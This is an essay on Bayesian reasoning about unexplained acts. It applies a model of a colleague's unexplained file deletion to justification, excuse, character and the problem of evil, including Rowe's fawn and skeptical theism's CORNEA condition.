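# What an unexplained act tells us about the agent who did it

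## What an unexplained act is, and what it could be evidence of

An unexplained act is something an agent does that looks wrong and for which observers can find no justification. How much should their failure to find one lower their confidence that the act was right, and how much should it lower their confidence that the agent is good? This question comes up in theology, law, international politics, offices and, recently, work on AI systems.

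A colleague deletes a file from a team's shared drive without telling anyone. The drive's record shows that she did it, but the people who relied on the file talk it over for ten minutes and can't think why. Nobody has asked her yet. One of them decides that she shouldn't have deleted it. Another decides that she shouldn't be trusted with shared files and starts keeping private copies. Distrusting her requires more evidence than disapproving of the deletion, but both people are relying on the same ten-minute conversation.

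### Justifying reasons, motives and excuses

Much of the confusion about unexplained acts comes from the word "reason". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (revised 2024), Alvarez and Way distinguish the considerations that favour an act from those the agent acted on. Suppose that a tax on sugary drinks would reduce child obesity. That fact favours the tax, but a corrupt Chancellor may introduce it only because it will help her husband's company, which sells low-sugar drinks. A justifying reason is a consideration that makes an act right or permissible all things considered, whether or not an observer knows of it, while a motive is what moved the agent to act.

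The words "all things considered" matter because it is easier to find some reason for an act than one that justifies it. A reason for an act can be outweighed by reasons against it. If the deleted file was two years out of date, that was a reason to delete it, but the deletion may still have been wrong if the rest of the team looked up old figures in it every week. People who say they "found no reason" usually mean that they found none weighty enough, so two observers who weigh reasons differently can make the same search and report different results.

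Philosophers also disagree about whether a fact can bear on what someone ought to do if she could not have known it. In an example of Judith Thomson's that Alvarez and Way discuss, if a woman flips a light switch at home, she will, by a freak coincidence, cause a flash of lightning in her neighbour's house and burn him badly. Some philosophers hold that a fact she could not have foreseen has no bearing on what she ought to do. Others give two verdicts: she ought to leave the switch alone relative to all the facts, but she may flip it relative to what she knows. This distinction is useful for unexplained acts because the first verdict is a judgement of the act, while the second is closer to a judgement of her.

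J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1957) distinguishes two ways a person accused of doing something bad can defend herself. She can justify the act by admitting that she did it and arguing that it was good, or at least permissible in the circumstances. Or she can excuse it by admitting that it was bad and arguing that it is unfair to say baldly that she did it, because somebody nudged her, or it was partly an accident, or she thought she was doing something else. In Austin's example, someone who drops a tea-tray is justifying the drop if she says that an emotional storm was about to break out, and excusing it if she says that there was a wasp. The colleague would be justifying the deletion if she said that the file contained customers' home addresses and had to be deleted at once, and excusing it if she said that she mistook the file for her own spare copy.

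Few excuses clear a person altogether. The average one, in Austin's phrase, gets us "only out of the fire into the frying pan". Somebody who has broken a dish may have no better defence than clumsiness, which is itself a fault. If the colleague deleted the wrong file because she had not read its name, she can answer the charge of spite but not the charge of carelessness. It is also sometimes unclear whether a defence is an excuse or a justification. Someone who pleads provocation may mean that the other person's conduct made him lose control (an excuse) or that it entitled him to hit back (a justification). Baron's *Excuses, Excuses* observes that both defences exculpate and that agreeing on how they differ has proved hard. Austin's rough distinction is good enough for most unexplained acts.

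An act can be fully explained and still have neither defence. Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. Anyone who has seen the play can explain the murder in detail, but nobody thinks the explanation justifies it. The puzzled team therefore wants to know both how the deletion came about and whether anything made it right.

### Judging the act and judging the agent

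People who see the deletion can conclude that no reason justified it. They can also conclude that the colleague is not good, meaning that she lacks the honesty, care or concern for others that a good colleague has. Either conclusion can be true while the other is false.

Good people do wrong things when they have the facts wrong. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Alvarez describes a host who serves his guests a cake without knowing it is poisoned. The poison is a conclusive reason against serving the cake, so on one standard view the host does the wrong thing. But if his ignorance is not his fault, he is not to blame. His act is an innocent error, meaning an unjustified act by a well-disposed agent who was mistaken, confused or badly informed. The colleague's act would also be an innocent error if somebody had wrongly told her that the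 whole team had moved to a new file.

A bad act can come from a good disposition as well as from an error about the facts. The blog post *Excuses and Responsibility* (2008) takes up "blameless wrongdoing", an idea familiar to consequentialists, the philosophers who judge acts by their results. A good disposition leads to better actions in general, but it can still lead someone astray on a particular day. The colleague may have a habit of clearing away dead files that has saved the team from a dozen muddles but this time removed something the team needed. Her bad act would then come from her character, but from a trait the team should be glad she has.

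The opposite combination is also possible. The Chancellor's tax is right, but her motive is corrupt. Alvarez and Way give another example, from Julia Markovits, in which someone runs into a burning house to save a child only because he expects praise and a reward. He does what he ought to do but deserves no credit for it. Suppose the colleague deleted the file to make a rival look disorganised, not knowing that its figures were badly wrong and that a client was about to rely on them. Somebody who discovers the wrong figures next week will have found a justification for the deletion, but it would be a mistake to apologise to her for that reason.

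A good agent also doesn't always have the justifying reason in mind. Captain Sullenberger landed an airliner that had lost all engine thrust, and everyone survived. He said afterwards that he had not been thinking about the lives at stake, and suggested that doing so would have distracted him. The danger to the passengers was clearly a reason for what he did. An observer who counted only the reasons he had in mind at the time would have misjudged him.

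Anyone who infers from a missing reason that an act was wrong, and from the wrong act that the agent is bad, has to defend both steps. If the act had a justification that nobody has discovered, it wasn't wrong, and the first step fails. An agent with only an excuse still acted wrongly, but the excuse means we can't infer from the act that the agent is bad.

### What "there was no reason for it" can mean

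The people around the colleague's empty chair are entitled to say only that they looked for a reason that would justify what she did and found none, not that there was none. Whether they found one depended on what they knew, how hard they looked, and whether the likely kind of reason would have been visible to them.

Whether a reason exists does not depend on any of that. The colleague's inbox may contain an instruction from the company's lawyers that justified the deletion, but which the search missed. Or somebody may recall a policy on old files and declare the matter closed, even though the policy did not cover this file and nothing else justified the deletion.

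If someone asks the colleague why she deleted the file and she will not say, her refusal is another act that may have its own reasons. It does not settle whether she had a good reason for the deletion. Some reasons disappear when they are explained. In an example that Alvarez and Way take from Mark Schroeder, Nate loves successful surprise parties and hates unsuccessful ones, and a surprise party is waiting at his house. A friend who knows about it can tell him that there is a very good reason to go home but that she cannot say what it is, since telling him would spoil the surprise. (Some philosophers deny that the party is a reason for Nate himself, since he could never act on it, but they allow that it may make going home good for him and give others a reason to encourage him to go.) The colleague might be in the friend's position if the file named someone who had made a confidential complaint.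 She might also be silent because she deleted the file to hide a mistake.

### How evidence works, in words

To judge how much to change his mind, an observer needs a notion of evidence that comes in degrees. Lin's *Bayesian Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the usual definition, on which evidence confirms a hypothesis exactly when learning it ought to raise a person's confidence in the hypothesis, and counts against the hypothesis exactly when learning it ought to lower that confidence. A failed search may therefore be evidence against the colleague while falling far short of proof.

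The prior is how confident someone is in a hypothesis before the evidence comes in. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. This use of "likelihood" is awkward because the word is a synonym for "probability" in ordinary English. Easwaran (2011), in *Bayesianism II*, finds it confusing, and Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem*, calls it "unfortunate, but now unavoidable". The Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by dividing one likelihood by the other. If one hypothesis makes the evidence twice as probable as its rival does, the Bayes factor is 2 (Skillful Reasoning, *Measuring the Strength of Evidence*).

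Suppose, with invented numbers, that we want to know whether the colleague deleted the file on purpose or by accident. If 20 of every hundred such deletions are deliberate and 80 are accidental, the prior for "on purpose" is 20%. Then somebody notices that she also emptied the drive's recycle bin. Assume that people who delete a file on purpose empty the bin 80% of the time, and people who delete one by accident do so 10% of the time. These likelihoods, 0.8 and 0.1, give a Bayes factor of 8. Among the hundred deletions, 16 deliberate ones and 8 accidental ones end with an empty bin. The observer should therefore now put the probability that she deleted the file on purpose at 16 in 24, or two-thirds.

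A Bayes factor of 8 has raised his confidence that the deletion was deliberate from 20% to about 67%. A slip is still a serious possibility, because slips were much more common to begin with. A friend of the colleague who started at 5% would end at about 30% on the same evidence. Bayesians disagree about which prior each of them should have started with. Lin describes subjective Bayesians, who permit any coherent prior, and objective Bayesians, who also require freedom from bias, which they take to mean spreading confidence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. These probabilities concern only whether she meant to do it. A deliberate deletion may be entirely justified, so the empty bin weakens the excuse that it was a slip without showing that she had no justification.

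In a textbook example of confirmation, the theory entails the evidence. Einstein's general theory of relativity entails that a massive body such as the Sun bends light, so confidence in the theory had to go up when astronomers observed the bending during the eclipse of 1919. The colleague's case is harder because no hypothesis about her character entails that a file will vanish on a given afternoon. Good and bad colleagues both delete files, so the deletion counts as evidence only to the extent that one hypothesis makes it more likely than the other does. Hawthorne's account in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory* centres on this comparison. If the deletion would be equally surprising from a good colleague and a bad one, it has a Bayes factor of 1 and is no evidence of which she is.

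### Why observers have to infer motives

The drive's record shows the deletion but not why she did it, and if asked, she could lie about her motive or be mistaken about it. Kant argues in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that people cannot be sure even of their own motives. Someone who examines her own good deed as strictly as she can may find nothing except duty that could have moved her to so great a sacrifice. She still cannot safely infer that no hidden impulse of self-love was the real cause, because we "can never fully get behind the covert incentives". In Kant's view, moral worth depends on the inner principles behind an action, which no one can see.

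An everyday example from Alvarez and Way makes Kant's claim easier to believe. Someone vacuums the house early in the morning. She will have no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She may know both facts and see both as reasons to vacuum then, but act on only one of them. Knowing all the reasons for the act is therefore not enough for her to know which one she acted on.

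Kant says that experience can never establish a person's motive with complete certainty. One motive can still be much more probable than another, and that is as much as the team could hope to establish about their colleague. Kant also worried about crediting people with nobler motives than they had. When an unexplained act looks wrong, observers are at least as likely to make the opposite error and mistake a slip for malice.

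How much we can infer about motives depends a good deal on who the agent is. Traditional theists hold that God knows everything, so he can never act from innocent error. This is why someone making the argument from evil can infer directly from suffering that nothing justifies that no such God exists. People make mistakes constantly, and those around them usually have some record of how they have behaved before. Employers act through several managers, who may each have had a different motive for the same dismissal. Rival states have reason to conceal their plans even when the plans are defensive. Investigators can often put an AI system through the same situation again and read the text it produced before it acted, though people still dispute whether anything inside such a system should be called a motive.

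## Calculating how much an unexplained act counts

The emptied recycle bin gave the team some evidence about whether their colleague meant to delete the file. They care more about whether the deletion was right and whether she is a good colleague. A small model shows how much the answers to these questions can differ. Its numbers are invented, and readers can substitute their own.

### A model of the deleted file

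Suppose every colleague is either good or bad, and a justifying reason to delete any given file exists with probability j. When such a reason exists, both kinds of colleague delete the file, though the bad one may have some other motive. When there is no such reason, a good colleague deletes the file by innocent error with probability e, and a bad one deletes it with probability b. The team then looks for a reason. If one exists, they find it with probability d, the detection probability. If none exists, they find nothing, because we assume they never talk themselves into a false one.

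A bad colleague can produce a deletion that nobody can explain in two ways. There may be a justifying reason which the search misses, and this has probability j(1 − d). Or there may be no reason and she deletes the file anyway, which has probability (1 − j)b. The sum of these is the likelihood of the evidence if she is bad. For a good colleague the sum is the same with e in place of b. Dividing the first sum by the second gives the Bayes factor for "bad" over "good":

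(j(1 − d) + (1 − j)b) / (j(1 − d) + (1 − j)e)

Suppose j is 0.1, b is 0.5, e is 0.02, and one colleague in ten is bad. Out of 10,000 occasions on which a colleague could delete a file, 9,000 involve good colleagues. They have a justifying reason on 900 of these and delete the file each time. On the other 8,100, they delete it by mistake 162 times. Bad colleagues delete the file on all 100 occasions when there is a justifying reason and on 450 of the 900 when there isn't. Of the 1,612 deletions in total, bad colleagues are responsible for 550 (34%), and 1,000 (62%) are justified.

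A search with a d of 0.9 explains 900 of the 1,000 justified deletions. The other 100 stay unexplained, along with all 612 unjustified ones. Bad colleagues account for 460 of these 712 unexplained deletions, or 65%, and 14% are justified. A search with a d of 0.1 explains 100 deletions, so the proportions stay close to what they were before the search.

| What the team knows | Bayes factor for "bad" | She is bad | A justifying reason exists |
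|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| She deleted the file | 4.7 | 34% | 62% |
| She deleted it, and a search with d = 0.1 found no reason | 5.0 | 36% | 60% |
| She deleted it, and a search with d = 0.9 found no reason | 16.4 | 65% | 14% |

The deletion makes it more likely both that the colleague had a justifying reason and that she is bad. Most colleagues are good, and good colleagues seldom delete a file without such a reason, so the deletion is evidence that there was one. Bad colleagues delete files far more often than good ones, so it is also evidence that she is bad. A team that trusts its members should at first think the deletion was probably justified, while trusting her somewhat less than before.

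### What a weak search leaves standing

The deletion and the failed search are separate pieces of evidence. The deletion alone multiplies the odds that she is bad by 4.7. The failed search multiplies them again, by about 3.5 if d is 0.9 and by about 1.07 if d is 0.1. Somebody who defends her by saying the team would never have found her reason is arguing that d is low. If he is right, the failed search is almost no evidence against her, and the team should go back to roughly 34%, not to 10%, because bad colleagues still delete files more often than good ones.

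Much of the philosophical debate about unseen reasons is in effect about d. Kraay (2007), in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, treats the central step in one well-known argument against God as a move from having no evidence of a justification to having evidence against one. Stephen Wykstra's condition CORNEA allows such a step only when things would probably look different to us if there were a justification. A failed search that doesn't meet this condition is at most weak evidence that no justification exists, but the act itself may still be evidence about the agent.

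The failed search affects the team's two questions differently. It multiplies the odds that the deletion was justified by 1 − d, so when d is 0.9 those odds fall to a tenth of what they were, regardless of how good and bad colleagues tend to behave. Its effect on her reputation also depends on b and e. If good colleagues deleted files without a reason exactly as often as bad ones, the search would still reduce the odds that the deletion was justified tenfold, but it would provide no evidence about her character.

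Suppose that innocent errors are common, perhaps because the team's folders have confusing names, so that e is 0.2 while d is still 0.9. After the failed search, the chance that she had a justifying reason is only 5%, so the deletion was almost surely unjustified. There is a 21% chance that she is bad and a 75% chance that she is a good colleague who made a mistake. The team would be right to tell her that she shouldn't have deleted the file, but the deletion isn't enough reason to start keeping private copies.

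This can happen even when errors are rare, if bad colleagues are rare enough. If e is 0.02 again but only one colleague in a hundred is bad, the same thorough and unsuccessful search leaves a 31% chance that the deletion was justified, a 55% chance that it was an innocent error and a 14% chance that she is bad. The Bayes factor is still 16.4, so the evidence against her is as strong as it was when the probability that she is bad came to 65%. That probability is lower now only because it was much lower before the deletion.

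Even a perfect search that found no justification would not prove that she is bad. If d were 1, the team would know that nothing justified the deletion, and the Bayes factor would be b divided by e, which is 25 with the original numbers. If one colleague in ten is bad to begin with, that gives a 74% chance that she is bad. The remaining 26% is the chance that she made an innocent error, which a search for justifying reasons cannot rule out.

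### Evil and ignorance

The argument from evil uses the same logic with different likelihoods. An all-knowing God makes no innocent errors, so e is zero. The rival hypothesis is usually that there is no God, so the argument also has no equivalent of a bad colleague's rate of deletion. We therefore only need to compare how probable the evidence is if God exists with how probable it is if he does not. "Evil" in this literature covers all physical and mental suffering as well as wrongdoing.

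Benton, Hawthorne and Isaacs (2016), in *Evil and Evidence*, separate two problems that this evidence raises. The problem of evil is that the world contains evil at all, and the problem of ignorance is that we don't know why God would permit it. They place the second under divine hiddenness, the debate over why, if God exists, so many people feel his absence or don't know he exists. The problem of evil corresponds to the deletion in the model, and the problem of ignorance to the failed search.

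We can illustrate the difference with 100 imaginary worlds, all equally probable. Suppose God exists in 50 of them, of which 15 contain evil and 35 do not. Of the 50 without God, 40 contain evil and 10 do not. Someone who learns only that there is evil can rule out the 45 worlds without it. God exists in 15 of the remaining 55, so her confidence that God exists should fall from 50% to 27%.

She then looks for God's reasons and finds none. If people in 10 of the 15 worlds with both God and evil could see his reasons, and nobody could see a justification in the worlds without God, only 5 of the remaining 45 worlds have God in them, and her confidence falls again to 11%. Skeptical theists object that we should not expect to see God's reasons for permitting evil, so not seeing them is little or no evidence that there are none. If they are right, God's reasons would be hidden in all 15 worlds,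 and her failure to see them would not be evidence against God. Her confidence would go back up to 27%, but not to the 50% she started with, because their point, like a low d, removes only the second piece of evidence.

An answer to the problem of evil need not also answer the problem of ignorance. We might still expect a God who would certainly permit some suffering to tell people why. In *Divine Hiddenness and Other Evidence* (2021), Anderson and Russell argue against the objection that hiddenness is only a special case of evil and so poses no further problem for someone who has dealt with evil.

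### The argument from paradise

Benton and colleagues argue that evil counts against God even before anyone has looked for his reasons. They ask us to imagine that the world were an Eden, full of pleasures and goods, with no pain or evil. They think this would be a fairly overwhelming argument for God, and that atheists in such a world would face a "problem of paradise". If the absence of evil would be evidence for God, then its presence must be evidence against him.

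That last step is a theorem of probability, and the hundred worlds show why it holds. God exists in 35 of the 45 worlds without evil, so learning that there was no evil would raise her confidence in God from 50% to 78%. Learning that there is evil lowers it to 27%. Her confidence before she learns either must be the average of these two figures, weighted by how probable each discovery is, so if one discovery would raise it, the other must lower it. If Eden and our world differ only in that ours contains evil, no one can consistently treat Eden as evidence for God and our world as neutral.

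They differ in more than that, according to the blog post *Trouble in Paradise* (2023). Eden has no evil and a great deal of good. A world with neither, such as an empty one, does not look like the work of a loving creator and may even be evidence against him. So the thought experiment shows that "no evil and much good" would favour God, but not that "no evil" alone would. The post illustrates this with a fair die. The hypothesis is that the die shows a number divisible by three, which has a probability of one in three. Learning that the number is not three and is greater than four raises this to one in two, because the die must show five or six. But learning that it is three makes the hypothesis certain. In the same way, evil could be evidence for God even though Eden would be too.

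We can get this result by changing the hundred worlds. Suppose that 45 of the 50 worlds without God are lifeless and therefore free of evil, while the other 5 have inhabitants who suffer. God now exists in 15 of the 20 worlds that contain evil, so learning that there is evil raises confidence that he exists from 50% to 75%. This happens because evil requires somebody to suffer it, and in this version worlds with God are far more likely to have inhabitants.

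This objection is sound, but the argument is fairly easy to repair. Anyone who wonders about evil already knows that there are living creatures, so we can take their existence as known from the start. Suppose also that every world with God in it has inhabitants. Then God exists in 50 of the 55 remaining worlds, or 91%, and learning that there is evil lowers this to 75%. Among inhabited worlds, evil again counts against God, even with numbers that seemed to make it count in his favour. A theist may still say that the existence of creatures more than makes up for their suffering, but that would be a separate argument for God, and the suffering would still count against him.

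### Callahan's reply

Callahan (2016), in *On the Problem of Paradise*, grants that the argument is valid on standard Bayesian assumptions, though she raises some doubts about its premises. Her main complaint is that the conclusion means less than it seems to, because it concerns someone who learns only that there is evil, perhaps from an oracle. Nobody finds out about evil in this way. When we observe evil in the world, we learn something more specific, and she thinks it is much harder to tell which hypothesis that more specific fact supports.

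Callahan is right that a specific fact can lower the probability of a conclusion even when the general fact it entails raises it. Suppose an oracle tells a manager only that the colleague deleted the file. With the original numbers, this raises the chance that she is bad from 10% to 34%. Now suppose the manager instead sees that she deleted the file and left a copy in a labelled folder, and that good colleagues who delete a file leave such a copy half the time, while bad ones do so only 5% of the time. The Bayes factor falls from 4.7 to just under 0.5, and the chance that she is bad is now 5%, below the original 10%. The oracle's statement is true, and the manager would be right to worry if he knew nothing else, but not once he knows about the copy.

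Describing the evidence too weakly can also distort the argument in the atheist's favour. In *What to Expect from the God of History*, Callahan (2022) finds an example in William Rowe's argument from evils such as a fawn's slow death after a forest fire. Rowe's evidence is that no good we know of justifies God in permitting such evils. He takes this to be false only if God exists and some known good justifies him. It is therefore automatically true if there is no God, and counts against God almost by construction. Callahan replies that from the same observations we can deduce that either oat milk contains no calcium or no known good would justify the fawn's suffering. This is certain if oat milk contains no calcium and less than certain if it does, so by Rowe's method the fawn's suffering would be evidence that oat milk contains no calcium.

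We actually learn something stronger from the fawn, which is that no good we know of would justify its suffering, whether or not God exists. That also rules out some worlds without God, those in which people could see a good that would have been reason enough. The hundred worlds included none of these. If 8 of the original 40 worlds with evil and no God were of this kind, confidence in God after the failed search would be 14% instead of 11%. The correction is small here but could be large with other numbers.

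Still, a more specific fact needn't favor God more than a vague one does. If we learned that the colleague had tried to wipe the drive's record of the deletion, the evidence against her would be stronger. Some arguments from evil already start from the specific facts. Paul Draper, whom Callahan quotes, takes as his evidence everything we observe and hear about pain and pleasure. He claims that all this is much more probable if nothing supernatural cares how creatures fare than if God exists. Draper may be wrong about those probabilities, but he doesn't leave out the specific facts. Callahan's reply therefore limits what the argument from paradise establishes, but it gives no reason to think that the full evidence is neutral.

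Her later paper adds a reason to doubt that anyone can assess even the oracle's news. To judge how surprising evil would be, we must imagine someone who doesn't yet know that there is any. Such a person would know no history, almost no biology, hardly any theology and nothing about what it is like to quarrel with a friend. If we asked her how likely evil is if God exists, she might reasonably say she has no idea. Callahan mentions, as a difficulty for this view, that young children are somewhat like this person and that some of them seem to lose confidence in God when they find out how much suffering there is.

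Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, goes further and proposes changing the rule for updating beliefs. Under the standard rule, someone who learns that a claim is true keeps her existing views about what would follow if it were true. Yablo thinks she should sometimes revise them, because learning that the claim is true may also change her mind about how it came to be true. But Callahan's point doesn't require a new rule, only that we update on everything we learn rather than on a summary of it.

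### Where the model breaks

Colleagues vary too much to sort into just two kinds, so suppose there are three groups. Say 60% of colleagues delete files without a justifying reason 2% of the time, 30% do so 10% of the time, and 10% do so half the time. After a failed search with a d of 0.9, the probability that the colleague is in the most careful group falls from 60% to 18%, and the probability that she is in the worst group rises from 10% to 50%. The probability that she is in the middle group rises only from 30% to 32%. A team that sorted colleagues only into good and bad would have to put the middle group in one or the other, and its verdict on her would depend a good deal on which it chose.

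Reasons also come in degrees. If the file's age was all that favoured the deletion, the model correctly treats the deletion as having no justifying reason. But a reason that falls just short of justifying an act is the kind that misleads a good colleague, so a team that discovers one should raise its estimate of e. If e goes from 0.02 to 0.2 and b stays the same, the chance that she is bad falls from 65% to 21%, even though the deletion is still unjustified.

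The assumption that searchers never find a false reason also overstates their reliability. Suppose they find a convincing but false reason half the time when no real one exists. Then a failed search with a d of 0.9 counts five to one against the deletion instead of ten to one. People who are equally likely to find a reason whether or not one exists learn nothing from failing to find one. The model also covers only a single act. The odds from a second unexplained deletion can't simply be multiplied in if the same hidden reason might explain both.

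Choosing a value for j is harder. In an office, someone could check past deletions and count how many turned out to be justified. If she thinks j is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, she can use 10%, because the likelihoods in the formula depend on j only through its average. If she has no idea what j is, the chance that the colleague is bad could be anywhere from 10%, if j is 1, to 74%, if j is 0, using the original numbers and a d of 0.9. Callahan doesn't have this problem when she comes home to drooping houseplants and wonders whether her partner watered them. She knows how those plants behave, so she can put the chance of drooping at 75% if he didn't water them and 5% if he did.

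Some skeptical theists say that we are in a far worse position with God, because we cannot assign any probability to the evil we observe on the assumption that he exists. This is a stronger claim than that his reasons would be hidden. It is an objection to the first piece of evidence as well as the second, because if the probability of evil with God is unknown, no one can claim that it is lower than the probability without him.

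Climenhaga (2025), in *If We Can't Tell What Theism Predicts*, argues that this defence leads to agnosticism. Anyone who wants to know how probable God is, given all the evidence, must use the probability of evil if God exists. If that number is unknown, so is the result, however strong the other evidence for God may be. Simek (2025), in *The Limits of Skeptical Theism*, argues that if the probability of each evil is unknown, the probability of the whole collection must be unknown too. On his view, skeptical theists cannot say that we can estimate the probability of the world's evil as a whole but not that of single evils such as the fawn's suffering. To remain theists, they have to stop claiming that either probability is unknown.

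Not knowing the number is also different from finding the evidence neutral. In the original hundred worlds, suppose we have no idea how many of the 50 with God contain evil, but still think that 40 of the 50 without him do. Our confidence that God exists should fall to zero if none of his worlds contains evil, but rise only from 50% to 56% if all of them do.

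## Whether we would have found a reason if there were one

The model of the deleted file used invented values of d. An office could get better values by checking how often its ten-minute conversations turn up the reason for something. Estimating how likely we are to find God's reasons is much harder, and philosophers of religion have argued about it for more than forty years. Much of their work applies to any agent.

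### Rowe's fawn

The fawn in the last section comes from William Rowe's 1979 argument for atheism. Lightning starts the forest fire, and the fawn suffers for five days before it dies. In *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil*, Rowe (2006) remarked that nothing else he wrote had received as much attention.

The University of Glasgow's *William Rowe on the Evidential Problem of Evil* sets out the argument's two premises. The first is that an all-powerful, all-knowing being could have prevented some intense suffering without losing a greater good or permitting something at least as bad. The second is that an all-knowing and wholly good being would prevent any such suffering. If both are true, no being is all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good. Most of the debate since 1979 has been about the first premise.

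Nobody can observe that a case of suffering serves no greater good, so Rowe has to infer it. Wykstra and Perrine, in *Foundations of Skeptical Theism* (2012), break the inference into three steps. First, however hard we try, we can see no good that would justify God in permitting the fawn's suffering. Second, it therefore appears that there is no such good. Third, there probably is none. The usual explanations of evil don't seem to explain the fawn's suffering, since the fawn has no free will to misuse and five days of agony will not improve its character. Eternal union with God might be good enough to justify almost anything, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* notes that it is hard to see how the burns would be connected to it.

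Rowe claimed that the fawn's suffering would be enough to turn an agnostic into an atheist if no evidence for God outweighed it, but he did not think this proved atheism. Perrine explains in *On An Epistemic Cornerstone of Skeptical Theism* that Rowe allowed theists with enough other evidence for God to reverse the argument. They could say that since God exists, some good must justify the suffering, even if nobody can think what it is. Someone whose best friend is accused of theft reasons the same way when she says there must be an explanation.

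### Wykstra's needle

Stephen Wykstra called Rowe's reasoning a noseeum inference, after a biting insect too small to see. He replied in 1984 that we can infer "there is none" from "we see none" only in some situations, and he proposed a test for them called CORNEA, the Condition Of ReasoNable Epistemic Access. Under CORNEA, a person may claim that something appears to be so, on the basis of her situation, only if she can reasonably believe that, "given her cognitive faculties and the use she has made of them", her situation would probably differ in some way she could discern if the thing were not so.

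The standard illustration is a doctor who drops a hypodermic needle on the floor, inspects it, sees no viruses and says that there appear to be none. A contaminated needle would look exactly like this one, so he isn't entitled to say even that, let alone that there are probably none. In the terms of the model, his search for viruses has a d of zero.

The needle may in fact be clean, but that would not entitle the doctor to say so, and CORNEA is about what he is entitled to claim. Wykstra and Perrine distinguish it from CORE, a principle about whether the evidence really is strong, whatever the person looking at it believes. A doctor whose teachers had all told him that viruses were visible might satisfy CORNEA and still violate CORE. Similarly, an office team may have good grounds for thinking its records are complete when half of them are missing, in which case its d is lower than it has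 reason to believe.

### Why God's reasons might be hard to see

CORNEA doesn't settle whether the fawn is like the needle. Skeptical theists argue separately that it is, mostly by analogy. Wykstra suggested that the gap between God's wisdom and ours is roughly the gap between an adult's and a one-month-old infant's. The infant has almost no chance of working out why its parents allow it some pain. By this analogy, if God had a reason for permitting the fawn's suffering, we should not expect to find it by thinking.

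O'Leary-Hawthorne and Howard-Snyder (1993), in *God, Schmod and Gratuitous Evil*, object that although an omniscient being would generally know far more than we do, that doesn't tell us what we are missing on any particular subject. A grandmaster knows far more about chess than a beginner, but both can see a checkmate one move away. They invent a being called Schmod, who is all-powerful and all-knowing and makes sure that every event has a sufficient cause. Physicists who think that some events are undetermined have to deny that Schmod exists. Somebody could tell them that Schmod is so wise that we should never expect to detect the causes he arranges, but hardly anyone thinks this should change their minds. If Schmod's omniscience isn't a good enough reason to doubt physics, God's omniscience isn't by itself a good enough reason to doubt Rowe's argument.

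The comparison helps Rowe less than it might seem. O'Leary-Hawthorne and Howard-Snyder think physicists are entitled to ignore Schmod because they are entitled to consider him very improbable from the start. An atheist can likewise ignore hidden goods if she is entitled to the same view of God. That may make her own belief reasonable, but it will not persuade a theist or help an agnostic who starts by giving God's existence a probability of 50%.

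The infant analogy therefore needs some reason to think that we are ignorant about this subject in particular. Wykstra argues that the wiser and more capable parents are, the more they plan for a distant future, whose goods the child can't yet see. This is a better argument because it is about where the reason would lie, in the distant future, and not just about how clever the agent is. A bright six-year-old whose parents move the family to a duller town may still have no idea that they are thinking about secondary schools.

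The analogy fits badly in another respect. Parents who take a baby for an injection hold it and talk to it, even though it will understand nothing they say. The baby's inability to understand their reasons would not explain a failure to comfort it. Someone who takes the comparison seriously should therefore expect God's reasons to be obscure but his presence to be fairly obvious. A one-month-old also can't look for reasons, while adults thinking about the fawn know what pain is and have some idea of what justifies permitting it in other cases. The six-year-old may be a closer match, since she misses many of her parents' reasons but understands why she has to take her medicine. This suggests that d is low for some reasons and high for others.

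Another analogy compares morality with physics. Much of how the physical universe works is hidden from casual observers, so if God created it, he may have given it moral depth too, with many of the goods he cares about hard to see. But people have found out a great deal about the hidden parts of physics by investigating them. In a passage Kraay quotes, William Alston tried to use this progress to help the theist, arguing that human knowledge has kept growing, so we presumably have much yet to learn about values and what it takes to realise them. Kraay replies that intellectual progress in general is too broad a fact to show anything about the fawn. A long history of people discovering that baffling evils were needed for some good after all would help, but there is no such history.

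Michael Tooley draws the opposite lesson from the past. He thinks several thousand years of moral inquiry have taught us to respond better to the kinds of good and bad we already recognised, without revealing new ones, and he concludes that there are probably no unknown kinds. Kraay reports two replies. Daniel Howard-Snyder suggests that moral discoveries may come in bursts, with long gaps between them. Michael Bergmann points out that we could have found every good we are ever likely to find and still be missing many. Bergmann's reply seems to me better, because we would see a long run without discoveries whether the remaining goods were permanently out of reach or there were none.

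A third comparison works even if there are no goods unknown to us. A novice watching a chess grandmaster knows that the grandmaster is trying to win, but can't see how a particular move will help. In the same way, we might know every good there is and still not see how permitting the fawn's suffering contributes to any of them. This analogy is stronger than the others because we already know that an act can have distant effects that are hard to trace. As Kraay notes, it also answers Tooley, since we could have a complete list of goods without knowing how each one comes about.

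Still, a chess game is over in a few hours, and then stronger players can explain the odd moves. No one has similarly explained what happened to the fawn. Also, a grandmaster gives up a knight because the rules and his opponent leave him no easier way to win, whereas it is hard to see what could limit an all-powerful being's options like this. This second difference is a reason to doubt that a justification exists, but it has no bearing on d because it doesn't show that we would find a justification if there were one.

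### Does CORNEA rule out ordinary induction?

Justin McBrayer objected in 2009 that CORNEA would rule out a good deal of sensible reasoning. Merlussi and Miranda quote his examples in *What's wrong with the counterfactual-based objection to CORNEA?* McBrayer's son Patrick almost always naps from two until four. It is now three o'clock, so McBrayer believes that Patrick is asleep. But if Patrick were awake today, perhaps because he had eaten something spicy for lunch, McBrayer would have the same evidence about his habits. Similarly, someone who holds one lottery ticket in a million believes that he will lose, but he would have the same evidence if he were about to win. CORNEA seems to imply that neither man has good evidence for his belief.

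McBrayer imagines a world where the belief is false but that is otherwise as much like ours as possible, and asks whether the evidence would be different there. Wykstra and Perrine reply that CORNEA wasn't meant this way. They take "if the hypothesis were false, the evidence would likely be different" to mean that the probability of the evidence, given that the hypothesis is false, is below 0.5.

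They show the difference with a revised lottery. Holt has two tickets. One is the only ticket in a Dutch church raffle, so it is certain to win, and the other is one of a million in a Catholic raffle. His brother Klep steals one of them, and Holt doesn't know which, so he should think there is about a 50% chance that he still has a winning ticket. Then Klep, who steals compulsively but always confesses truthfully, admits that he took the Dutch ticket. Holt should now be almost certain that he will lose.

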